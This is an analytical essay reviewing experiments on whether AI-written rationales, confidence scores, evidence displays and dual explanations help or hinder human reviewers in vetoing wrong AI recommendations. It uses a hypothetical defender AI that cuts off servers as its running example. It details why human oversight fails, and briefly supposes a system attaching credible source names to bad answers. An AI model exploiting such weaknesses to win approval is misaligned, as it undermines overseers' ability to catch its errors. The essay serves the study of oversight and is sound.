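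Most of the trials in this section recruited people online and paid them a few dollars for a short session. Marusich and colleagues paid $5 for about 20 minutes, and Casolin and colleagues gave their online workers a bonus of five cents per correct answer. Mistakes in these trials did no serious harm, and higher stakes may make people more careful. Casolin and colleagues cite five experiments in which people engaged more with explanations when they could earn more by being right. This suggests that online trials may exaggerate over-reliance among people who are accountable for the result.

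The AI's error rate could matter just as much. It was 17% for the moles, 42% for the birds and roughly 24% to 33% for the incomes and exam results. A company would be unlikely to let a defender AI cut off servers by default if it were wrong that often. When only one alert in a hundred is wrong, reviewers may stop looking for errors, or they may know normal alerts so well that an odd one stands out. Most of these trials kept the AI's accuracy at one level, so they don't show which is more likely.

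The lay participants may be a better model for some professionals than they first appear. The physicians were experts in medicine, but they were right about those photographs one time in nine, and the clearest sign that knowledge protected anyone came from comparing them with students on the same task. If knowledge of the particular case protects a reviewer, a job title is a poor guide to who is protected. An engineer who built the invoicing server can check the defender AI's three sentences against what she knows about the administrator's travel plans and the new backup provider. A colleague covering the night shift for another team's system has only the three sentences, much like a lay person looking at a mole.

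## Why a written rationale makes people agree

A night-shift colleague who has only the defender AI's three sentences might accept them for several reasons. They read well and, unlike a bare alert, give a rationale. Reading them takes seconds she could have spent on the login record, and afterwards she may feel she understands an incident she hasn't looked into. She may also reasonably think that the system is usually right. Any of these could lead her to approve, so a rise in agreement isn't enough to identify the cause. Experimenters have to change one factor while holding the others constant, and few have managed to do this.

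### Coherence as a sign of correctness

A clear argument from a human writer is a fairly reasonable sign of competence, because people who don't know a subject usually explain it badly. This connection is weaker for language models. Marusich and colleagues point out that a model can write more or less persuasively however confident it is in its prediction, so how convincing an explanation is may have little to do with whether it is accurate.

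In a study first described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of such text in a real selection process. They had 228 people screen 48 entries to the 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds annual competitions for social ventures. Using a rubric, the screeners decided whether each entry met a minimum standard. Some criteria were objective, meaning that facts could settle them, and others were matters of opinion. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or seeing the same recommendation with a written rationale. They collected 3,002 decisions.

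Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 agreed with it about 75% of the time, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study's latest version by the technology company Okoone. Screeners without AI reached the same verdict as GPT-4 54% of the time. A 2025 abstract reposted on the blog Ethical Psychology gives the difference as 19 percentage points.

The rationale increased agreement further, but only for some decisions. In the first version of the study, adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners who read a rationale followed the advice 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict. The 72 screeners classed as experts behaved much like the other 156, although "expert" meant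 that they were affiliated with MIT Solve, for example as employees, sponsors or reviewers.

This pattern makes sense if fluent text matters most when readers have nothing to check it against. The engineer can look up the unusual login in a log, but the claim that the activity "resembles the early stage of a ransomware attack" is closer to an opinion. If the screening results apply here too, that claim is the most likely to sway her.

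### Did the rationales improve decisions?

The researchers measured quality by comparing screeners' decisions with those of a panel of four experts, and their conclusion has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than screeners without AI. The newest abstract, for a November 2026 talk announced by the innovation research group TECHNIS, reported that bare recommendations improved decisions compared with no AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. Neither version found rationales better than bare recommendations.

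In the newer analysis, the loss comes from rejections. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including when the experts would have advanced it. Okoone adds that screeners let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected. In this study, an error is a disagreement with four experts, since nobody knows how the rejected ventures would have turned out.

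According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues connect the effect to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news, and to the ease of justifying a rejection, which changes nothing. Both tendencies favoured rejection in their task. With a defender AI, negativity bias would favour cutting off a server, because an alert is bad news about it, but the ease of justifying no change would favour refusing, because cutting it off is drastic. The screening experiment can't show which tendency would be stronger.

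In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues also examined the rationales. Screeners agreed more with rationales that were more persuasive and more consistent across the rubric's criteria, which suggested to the researchers that people use coherence as a shortcut. But they did not assign persuasiveness at random. GPT-4 can presumably write a more damning and more consistent critique of a very weak entry, which most screeners would have rejected anyway. Unless the analysis fully accounts for the quality of each entry, some of the apparent effect of the rationales is due to that quality. The consistency was also poor evidence because, as in the used-car trial, one model had produced all the verdicts.

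Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes. People caught 16.2% of them after reading the AI's explanation and 37.5% after seeing a number for its confidence, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of their paper called this a "persuasion paradox", but an August 2026 revision dropped that language. In the revision, the differences among the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Comparing the explanation with the number also can't establish whether the explanation made people worse at catching mistakes or the number made them better.

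### Making the text more persuasive

If convincing prose makes people agree, more convincing prose should make them agree more often. Marusich and colleagues, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, tested this in an experiment on incomes and exam results. They assigned 80 people to each of four displays (the bare prediction and three increasingly persuasive texts).

The design separates the effect of the wording from that of the advice. The prompts to GPT-4o differed only in their last instruction, and the researchers used only cases in which all three prompts produced the same prediction. The texts were similar in length and reading difficulty. They appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only after the last word, which gave people a reason to read the text.

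The researchers registered three predictions in advance, and none came true as stated. Accuracy did not fall as the text became more persuasive. Agreement with the AI was highest with the neutral style, though they had expected it to rise with each increase in persuasiveness. They also expected people's confidence to become a worse guide to their accuracy, but found no evidence that it did.

So ordinary explanatory prose was enough to increase agreement, and adding rhetoric didn't increase it further. This weakens Lane and colleagues' analysis as evidence that persuasiveness itself drives agreement. But the extreme text may have been too exaggerated to work, and a more skilful writer might have done better.

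The remaining results come from unplanned, exploratory analyses and need confirmation. In one, people who read explanations agreed more often with wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues infer that these people were worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but they did not calculate d′. In another, people responded more slowly to the extreme text but were no more accurate.

The last exploratory analysis counted the people who were more accurate than the AI. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 beat the AI with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral text, 18 with persuasive text and 19 with extremely persuasive text. The difference was not statistically significant. Each person made only 20 decisions, so one lucky guess could put someone above the AI.

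Every text in this experiment supported the model's actual prediction. None was written to deceive, so the results provide little evidence about systems that try to deceive people.

### The effect of any reason at all

A rationale might also reassure people simply by being there. Psychologists call a reason that contains no information "placebic". In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to use a photocopier ahead of other people. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 93% if told "because I have to make copies", and 94% if given a real reason, being in a rush.

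The empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger. With twenty pages to copy, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, while 42% agreed when they heard the real one. If vetoes work the same way, an empty rationale would do most of its harm on routine alerts, where accepting seems minor, and less on a decision to cut off a hospital's records. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment with 120 people at a photocopier.

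Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations, which give no real information, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study was small and measured trust, which people can report without acting on it.

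More recent results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of human judges, and the models' confidence was about the same whether the explanation was written for the right week or the wrong one. In the dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues, text that dermatologists rated as poor still moved lay people towards the AI's answer, though lay readers may well have found some useful information in it.

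In a study described in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI. On a seven-point scale, their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among those who read no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Explaining the particular recommendation lowered the intention to appeal only slightly more than describing the AI in general.

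The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that they were treated with respect. That may not apply to an engineer looking at an alert. The participants were also imagining themselves as the losing party and had no way to know whether the ruling was right. Still, an appeal is the closest thing a litigant has to a veto, and both explanations made people less inclined to appeal.

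A cleaner test would show reviewers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, each with a real rationale, an empty one or none, and count how many they veto. If empty rationales reduced vetoes as much as real ones did, the content of the real rationales could not be the cause.

### Attention moves away from the case

An explanation could also make people miss errors without making them trust the system more. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something like this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Every version of the model made the same predictions, but only some participants could see how it calculated them.

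People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better. They did not follow its predictions more closely overall, but they were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of d′ than a rise in c. In the mole trial, by contrast, text increased agreement with right and wrong advice alike. The participants in the simple-model study saw arithmetic, though, and a written rationale might distract people more or less than numbers do.

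*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study participants who received AI advice on nurses' shift plans, with or without explanations. With explanations, they looked more at the explanation area and less at the plan they had to decide on. The researchers conclude that participants used the explanations as a substitute for checking the plan themselves.

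Yet the participants did not accept significantly more advice, and their confidence did not change, although several said that explanations made them more willing to act on it. This experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations redirect attention, but not the claim that this changes decisions. Redirected attention might change decisions only when the plan contains a mistake that a careful look would reveal, as some of the apartments did.

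Lane and colleagues recorded their screeners' mouse activity. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. They may have found grounds for the override by clicking, or, just as possibly, they already doubted the recommendation and clicked to find grounds to reject it. In the 2026 version, the researchers argue that people rely on rationales instead of checking independently, and they treat this loss of checking as the main mechanism. Effort may be part of the reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how people tend to skip an explanation that is as hard to work through as the task itself.

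The engineer reads three sentences that contain everything the defender AI found relevant. The administrator is travelling this week, which would change the engineer's mind, but that fact is in a calendar the sentences don't mention. Studying the alert more closely leaves the engineer less time to think of the calendar.

### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), Lane and colleagues see this risk in rationales, because fluent text can make readers feel they understand a decision when they have only read a convincing account of it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites research in which readers of very clear explanations read more into the text than it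 conveyed and often stayed overconfident in their misreadings.

Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested this with displays that showed how much each feature had contributed to an AI's prediction. People without technical training felt that they understood the AI, but this feeling weakened once the researchers examined their understanding. The experiment isolated this illusion of understanding, but not its effect on whether people accept wrong advice.

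Studies have found different effects of written explanations on confidence. In *Explaining Too Much?*, people who read a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted the AI more but did not solve more problems. The Daily AI Digest describes what is evidently the same study and adds that long reasoning traces lowered people's scores. When lay people read text about wrong diagnoses of moles, their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. Among physicians, however, text was associated with a closer match between confidence and accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found no effect in either direction.

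Prior knowledge could explain the physicians' result, and constant feedback could explain that of Marusich and colleagues, since it would soon reduce unearned confidence. People who review a defender AI's actions rarely get such feedback. They may learn within hours that they approved isolating a healthy server, but if they approve one of several plausible actions against a real intruder, they may never find out whether another would have been better.

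### When deferring is the sensible choice

A simpler explanation for all these results is that people reasonably follow the AI because it is usually right. The evidence for this is strong. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 234 of the 320 participants were no more accurate than the AI, so accepting every prediction would not have made them less accurate. The used-car buyers would also have done better that way.

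Signal detection theory shows when this is the best policy. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let A and V again be the harm from a wrong approval and a needless veto. At a level of suspicion x, the curve for wrong recommendations is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for right ones. A veto is worthwhile when this ratio, multiplied by wA, exceeds (1 − w)V. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

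c = ln[(1 − w)V / (wA)] / d′

If a system is wrong 25% of the time, and wrong approvals and wrong vetoes are equally harmful, the best threshold c is ln 3 (about 1.1) divided by d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.3, like the used-car buyers, should set c at about 3.7 and so almost never veto. With a d′ of 1, the best threshold catches 27% of the system's errors and raises accuracy from 75% to about 78%. With a d′ of 2, it catches 67% and raises accuracy to about 87%. People who can hardly tell right advice from wrong are therefore correct to go along with a fairly good system.

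Although this argument justifies following the recommendation, it does not explain why people follow it more often after reading a rationale. In the experiments by Lane and by Marusich and their colleagues, the advice was the same with and without the text, so the system's track record was the same too. By Bayes' rule, the text should raise a reader's confidence in the advice only if such text is more likely to accompany a right recommendation than a wrong one. If a model writes equally convincing prose in both cases, the prose gives the reader no reason to agree more often.

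There are two exceptions. People who know enough to recognise a bad reason do learn something from the text, because they can take a flawed argument as a sign that the machine's answer may be wrong. And people who had been too sceptical may make better decisions because the text leads them to agree more often, even if its reasoning is poor, which is probably why text made lay people more accurate at judging moles.

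The defence also fails for a reviewer whose job is to find the exceptions. Suppose that a defender AI is wrong once in 100 recommendations and that a wrong approval does 20 times as much harm as a needless veto. In 1,000 recommendations, its ten errors, if approved, do as much harm as 200 needless vetoes. A reviewer who accepts everything is 99% accurate but prevents none of this harm. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 and the best possible threshold removes only about 5% of the harm, and one with a d′ of 2 removes about 40%, after counting the needless vetoes.

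Accepting everything may be the right policy for a reviewer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones, but then the company didn't need to pay for a reviewer. If it wants the veto to reduce harm, it needs to raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell them apart, and a rationale that only makes people more willing to agree doesn't do that.

Even a capable reviewer may not find careful checking worthwhile. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose that checking an alert properly takes a dollar's worth of effort and one alert in 100 is wrong. The bonus for each caught error must then be at least $100 to cover the effort, even if the reviewer catches every one.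 If one alert in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must be at least $1,000. Without such a reward, agreeing is the rational choice for the reviewer, even when careful checking would be better for the company.

Deference may also weaken the skill that makes checking worthwhile. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher on human judgement argues from their own studies that people in highly automated work gradually lose the capacity to resist conformity and detect errors, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. If that is right, a reviewer who sensibly accepts alerts for a year will end up with a lower d′, and by the formula above she should then veto even less.

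## What helps reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones only if something on her screen differs between the two and she notices the difference before she has to decide. Fluent prose often doesn't provide that difference, because a model can write it for either kind of recommendation. Researchers have tried several designs that might do better, and the most useful account of when they work is based on how hard it is to check an answer.

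### Drawn paths and weighted factors

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person check whether the recommendation is correct. For a single decision, the time and effort this takes matter much more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached its answer.

Suppose an AI claims that a large maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. To confirm this unaided, a person would have to solve the maze, which may mean exploring dozens of dead ends. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow but checking a proposed one is quick.

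Suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default and lists how heavily it weighted her income, debts and credit history. The loan officer can see that the weights look sensible, but he can't tell from them whether the prediction is right. Her file doesn't show whether she will repay, since one of two applicants with identical files may repay and the other default. No explanation can therefore make the forecast as easy to check as a path through a maze.

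The same kind of explanation can help reviewers catch errors in one task but not in another. In Fok and Weld's examples, a reviewer can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise, because the critic may condemn the film in the next paragraph. By the same logic, a highlighted line in a log can show whether an administrator account logged in from abroad, but not whether the person who logged in was an intruder.

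Even a path drawn through a maze allows only a one-sided check. If the path crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may exist. Similarly, if a reviewer finds a false claim in the defender AI's alert, the AI has given a bad reason for the alert, but the server may still have an intruder on it.

Drawn paths also help less when people have to judge which option is best. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a line to that exit shows only that the exit is reachable. Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three exits. The engineer has the same problem, because proof of an intruder doesn't show that isolating the invoicing server is better than locking the administrator's account.

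To support their account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three people also achieved it with just a recommendation and a confidence score. Doing better than the AI alone is a demanding test, because people can't pass it by agreeing with the AI more often. But Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, presumably knowing the results, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to see it as checkable.

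### Whether a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea with mazes. In their model, people weigh the effort of solving a task themselves or checking the AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, so over-reliance is a choice. It should persist when checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, as when someone must read both a passage and the AI's argument about it. The researchers think this is why many earlier trials found no benefit from explanations.

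In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to choose the one true exit of a maze from four options. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time without it. Half saw only the AI's choice, and the other half also saw its route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

The line made no difference to over-reliance in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected it to help in those 25 squares wide. In mazes 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose, according to an unplanned analysis. Over-reliance can fall because people reject more advice, but when an AI is right four times out of five, rejecting its advice indiscriminately would usually lower accuracy. The line therefore probably raised d′, although Vasconcelos and colleagues did not calculate it.

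Two further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use. One version replaced the line showing the route with a list of moves ("left, up, right"), which describes the route just as fully but takes much longer to check. Explanations that took less effort reduced over-reliance more. This is good evidence that the effort of checking caused the difference, since the content of an explanation can stay the same while the effort changes. In another experiment, paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

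The earlier arithmetic about bonuses for overseers also gives a time limit for each check. If w is again the share of wrong recommendations and B is the value of catching an error, measured in the reviewer's time, a check that always reveals an error is worth doing when it takes less than w × B. If one alert in 100 is wrong and catching an error is worth an hour of an engineer's time, the limit is 36 seconds. A sensible engineer won't spend three minutes searching through logs to confirm an alert, but she might do the check if the login record and the administrator's calendar appear side by side and she can compare them in 20 seconds.

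Errors in the mazes were also unusually easy to catch, because every wrong answer contained a visible fault. By contrast, a security AI that mistakes a backup provider for an attacker may cite only accurate log entries. An engineer who checks those entries will find them all true, even though the AI has misinterpreted them.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Another approach is to have the system give arguments against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems that people could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants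 judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. The fifth read a dual explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

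| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 60.4% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 60.4% |

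People who read the full trace could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well, as measured by d′, as people who read the dual explanation. The d′ values therefore support just part of Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the dual explanation truly improved this ability. The formats differed in c, which measures people's general leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers. The trace and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, while the dual explanation left their leaning where it was without an explanation. People also accepted wrong answers least often with the dual explanation.

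Each group judged only 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, even assuming independent judgements. The gap in d′ of nearly 0.4 between the dual explanation and no explanation could be due to chance. Still, half of the answers were wrong, so people could not improve their accuracy just by agreeing more often, as they could in many of the earlier trials.

The reasons against the answer may have contributed little to any improvement, because the model had to produce them for right and wrong answers alike. In the paper's worked example, the answer is right, and the objections list mistakes that someone could make with such an integral without identifying one in the solution. Objections that appear beside every answer are no more informative than praise that does. They may just offset the influence of the favourable argument, which would explain why c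 did not change.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers as correct and were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Confusing reasoning may be a useful warning sign, or people may have disliked traces for answers they already doubted.

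Whether to add objections to a defender AI's alerts also depends on how rarely the AI is wrong. If reviewers behaved as these participants did and ten recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, those reading the dual explanation would catch about five of the errors but veto about 320 of the 990 correct recommendations. Real reviewers would surely veto less often once they knew how reliable the system was, but then they would also catch fewer errors. A d′ of 0.5 is too low for any veto threshold to work well at that error rate.

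The dual explanation is also slow to read. The prompt allowed 250 words for each side, so the longest versions would take about two minutes at an ordinary reading speed. A defender AI could give one objection in a single sentence, but this trial did not test anything that short.

In an earlier experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested Tim Miller's proposal that an AI should present the case for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the person. The 375 participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each. One group worked alone, and another got a recommendation. A third got a recommendation along with lists of the facts that counted for and against a high income. The fourth got no recommendation but could open these lists with two buttons.

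Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.154). Participants gave probabilities, so the results don't yield a d′ or c. The score used, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, was best with a bare recommendation and worst in the group with the buttons. People took about 41 seconds per case with a bare recommendation, 52 with the buttons, and 56 to 57 when the lists appeared automatically. The lists therefore added 10 to 16 seconds per case without detectably improving accuracy.

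Kornowicz calls the lists evidence, but they showed how much each fact had influenced a statistical model, like the weights in the loan forecast. Verifiability theory would predict that such lists don't help. The theory is less consistent with a similar study by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes. Participants in that study judged house prices as low, medium or high. Those who saw evidence for several options without a recommendation made better decisions and took no longer.

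### When step-by-step reasoning helped

The strongest evidence that a written rationale can improve expert decisions comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to each diagnose 20 real patients from short descriptions and scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses and had no time limit.

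One group worked alone, and three had help from GPT-4. The first of these got GPT-4's plain output, a diagnosis with at most a brief justification. The second got five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short comment. The third got a step-by-step explanation leading to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain output (95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2). Neither plain output nor lists significantly improved accuracy over working alone. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step version helped because radiologists could better judge GPT-4's advice when they could follow its reasoning.

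If so, the radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses less often. The table shows how often their diagnoses matched GPT-4's. To keep the rates comparable, it covers only cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. d′ and c are calculated from these rates.

| Format | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.79 | 0.39 |
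| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.84 | 0.41 |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.32 | 1.00 |

With the step-by-step explanation, radiologists in these cases followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as with the plain output, and they were not noticeably better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. The rates are imperfect because they count a radiologist who reached the same diagnosis independently as having followed GPT-4, but they show no sign that the longer explanation helped anyone catch an error.

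Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, against 15 with the plain prompt. Radiologists followed about nine in ten right diagnoses, so one more right case could account for up to about 4.5 points of the gain. Another part may have come from cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step version and 81.2% with the plain output. Following a right diagnosis despite a flawed explanation improves accuracy, but it is little evidence of careful checking.

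Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage over the plain output (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where the output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy with AI support was around 90% or more in that subset, so GPT-4 was probably right in most of those cases, and the subset can show little about whether radiologists caught its errors.

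The trial still differs in some ways from those in which text increased deference. The radiologists were experts judging cases in their own field, so they could compare each step with the scan. A radiologist can check a step such as "imaging reveals numerous masses in the liver" in seconds, whereas a lay person looking at a mole can't make such a check. That would explain why the longer rationale did no harm. The comparison is also unusual because the plain output already included a short rationale in many cases. The plain output averaged 63 words and the step-by-step version 189, so the trial mainly compares a short rationale with a long one.

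Reading the extra 126 words takes about half a minute. When a separate analysis controlled for decision time, output length and the length of the radiologist's answer, the advantage over the plain output shrank to about 2.5 points. The radiologists had no time limit, unlike a reviewer who has 90 seconds.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse at protecting radiologists from errors, which matters for any plan to show reviewers alternatives. When the first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so people stop considering what isn't on it. Unlike the dual explanation, the list mostly gave reasons why the first option fitted best, and several of its comments gave reasons against the alternatives.

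### Evidence on the same screen

If checking protects reviewers from errors, the most direct way to help them is to show them the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. An AI judged each of eight claims true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could click boxes on the same screen to open two documents the AI had used. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

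One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The third group instead read a sentence that only restated the verdict and its score.

People accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.0 that barely differed between groups. People shown an explanation of the verdict accepted slightly more often (c of 0.22), and those shown an explanation of uncertainty slightly less often (0.05), than people shown neither (0.12), but none of these differences was statistically significant. With evidence one click away, explanations seem to have made little difference.

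People checked less when they had explanations. In the group without them, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. The explanations apparently replaced some of the reading, just as they drew people's gaze away from the shift plans in the nurse-scheduling study. This time, however, reading less did not detectably worsen people's decisions. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people could often judge a claim from the explanation and one document.

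Warren and colleagues can't say how much the documents improved decisions, because everyone in this trial could open them. Participants had a d′ of 1.0, compared with 0.3 for the used-car buyers, but the two tasks are too different for that gap to measure the documents' effect. The trial did show that people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies where AI answers linked to outside pages, just 10% to 28% of people clicked the links.

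Evidence takes time to read. Sessions averaged about 30 minutes, including instructions and a questionnaire, which left less than four minutes per claim. In pilot sessions without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the five-minute limit.

Readers can also trust documents for the wrong reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. Some gave more weight to documents that contained statistics, although statistics alone could not show that a source was reliable. A similar problem arises when a defender AI selects log entries for the engineer. She can check each entry it shows her, but she doesn't see the rest.

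Sources may also help people who never open them. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Sunnie Kim and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues describe what seems to be the same experiment and report that people clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that the names of credible sources caused much of the effect. If so, the effect would vanish or reverse once a system learned to attach respectable names to bad answers.

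### Contradictions and uncertainty

Kim and colleagues also found that inconsistencies in an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers. Inconsistencies are easy to catch because a reader needs no outside knowledge to see that two statements can't both be true. If the defender AI writes that the administrator logged in from Brazil and, two sentences later, that nobody logged in, the engineer can object without opening a log. One of Warren and colleagues' participants described the same thing: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

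A fall in over-reliance doesn't show that contradictions raise d′, since they could also make people suspicious of good answers that contain a careless sentence. Contradictions should raise d′ if they are more common in wrong recommendations than in right ones. But the absence of contradictions is only weak evidence that a recommendation is right. In the used-car trial, people were reassured when the AI's two verdicts agreed, although agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Reviewers who had learned to look for contradictions could easily make the same mistake when they found none.

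A more common approach is to display the system's own uncertainty. In signal detection terms, a confidence score can help in two ways. It can help the reviewer judge how far to trust the system in general, and so where to set the criterion for approval. If the score is lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, it can also help the reviewer tell them apart.

In the fact-checking trial, people used the AI's verdict in 62.6% of cases when its certainty was above 50%, and in 46.5% when it was lower. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have high certainty. The certainty score therefore did not indicate whether a verdict was right, and the 16-point difference was a shift in c alone.

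Confidence scores usually carry some information. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which seeing the scores helped people match their trust to the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell which recommendations with the same score were right. A company could also use the score without a reviewer, for example by having the defender AI ask for approval, instead of acting by default, whenever its confidence is low. A reviewer is useful to the extent that she knows something the score leaves out.

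A confidence score takes almost no time to read compared with prose. It is a good complement to evidence because busy reviewers can use it to decide which alerts to check properly. In the calculation above, a low score raises w for that alert. If the system is wrong on one low-confidence alert in ten, the same engineer should be willing to spend up to six minutes checking each one.

### Deciding before the AI does

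Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which try to make people think harder instead of changing what they see. These may require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, to wait before the AI's advice appears, or to ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), on judgements about the nutritional content of meals.

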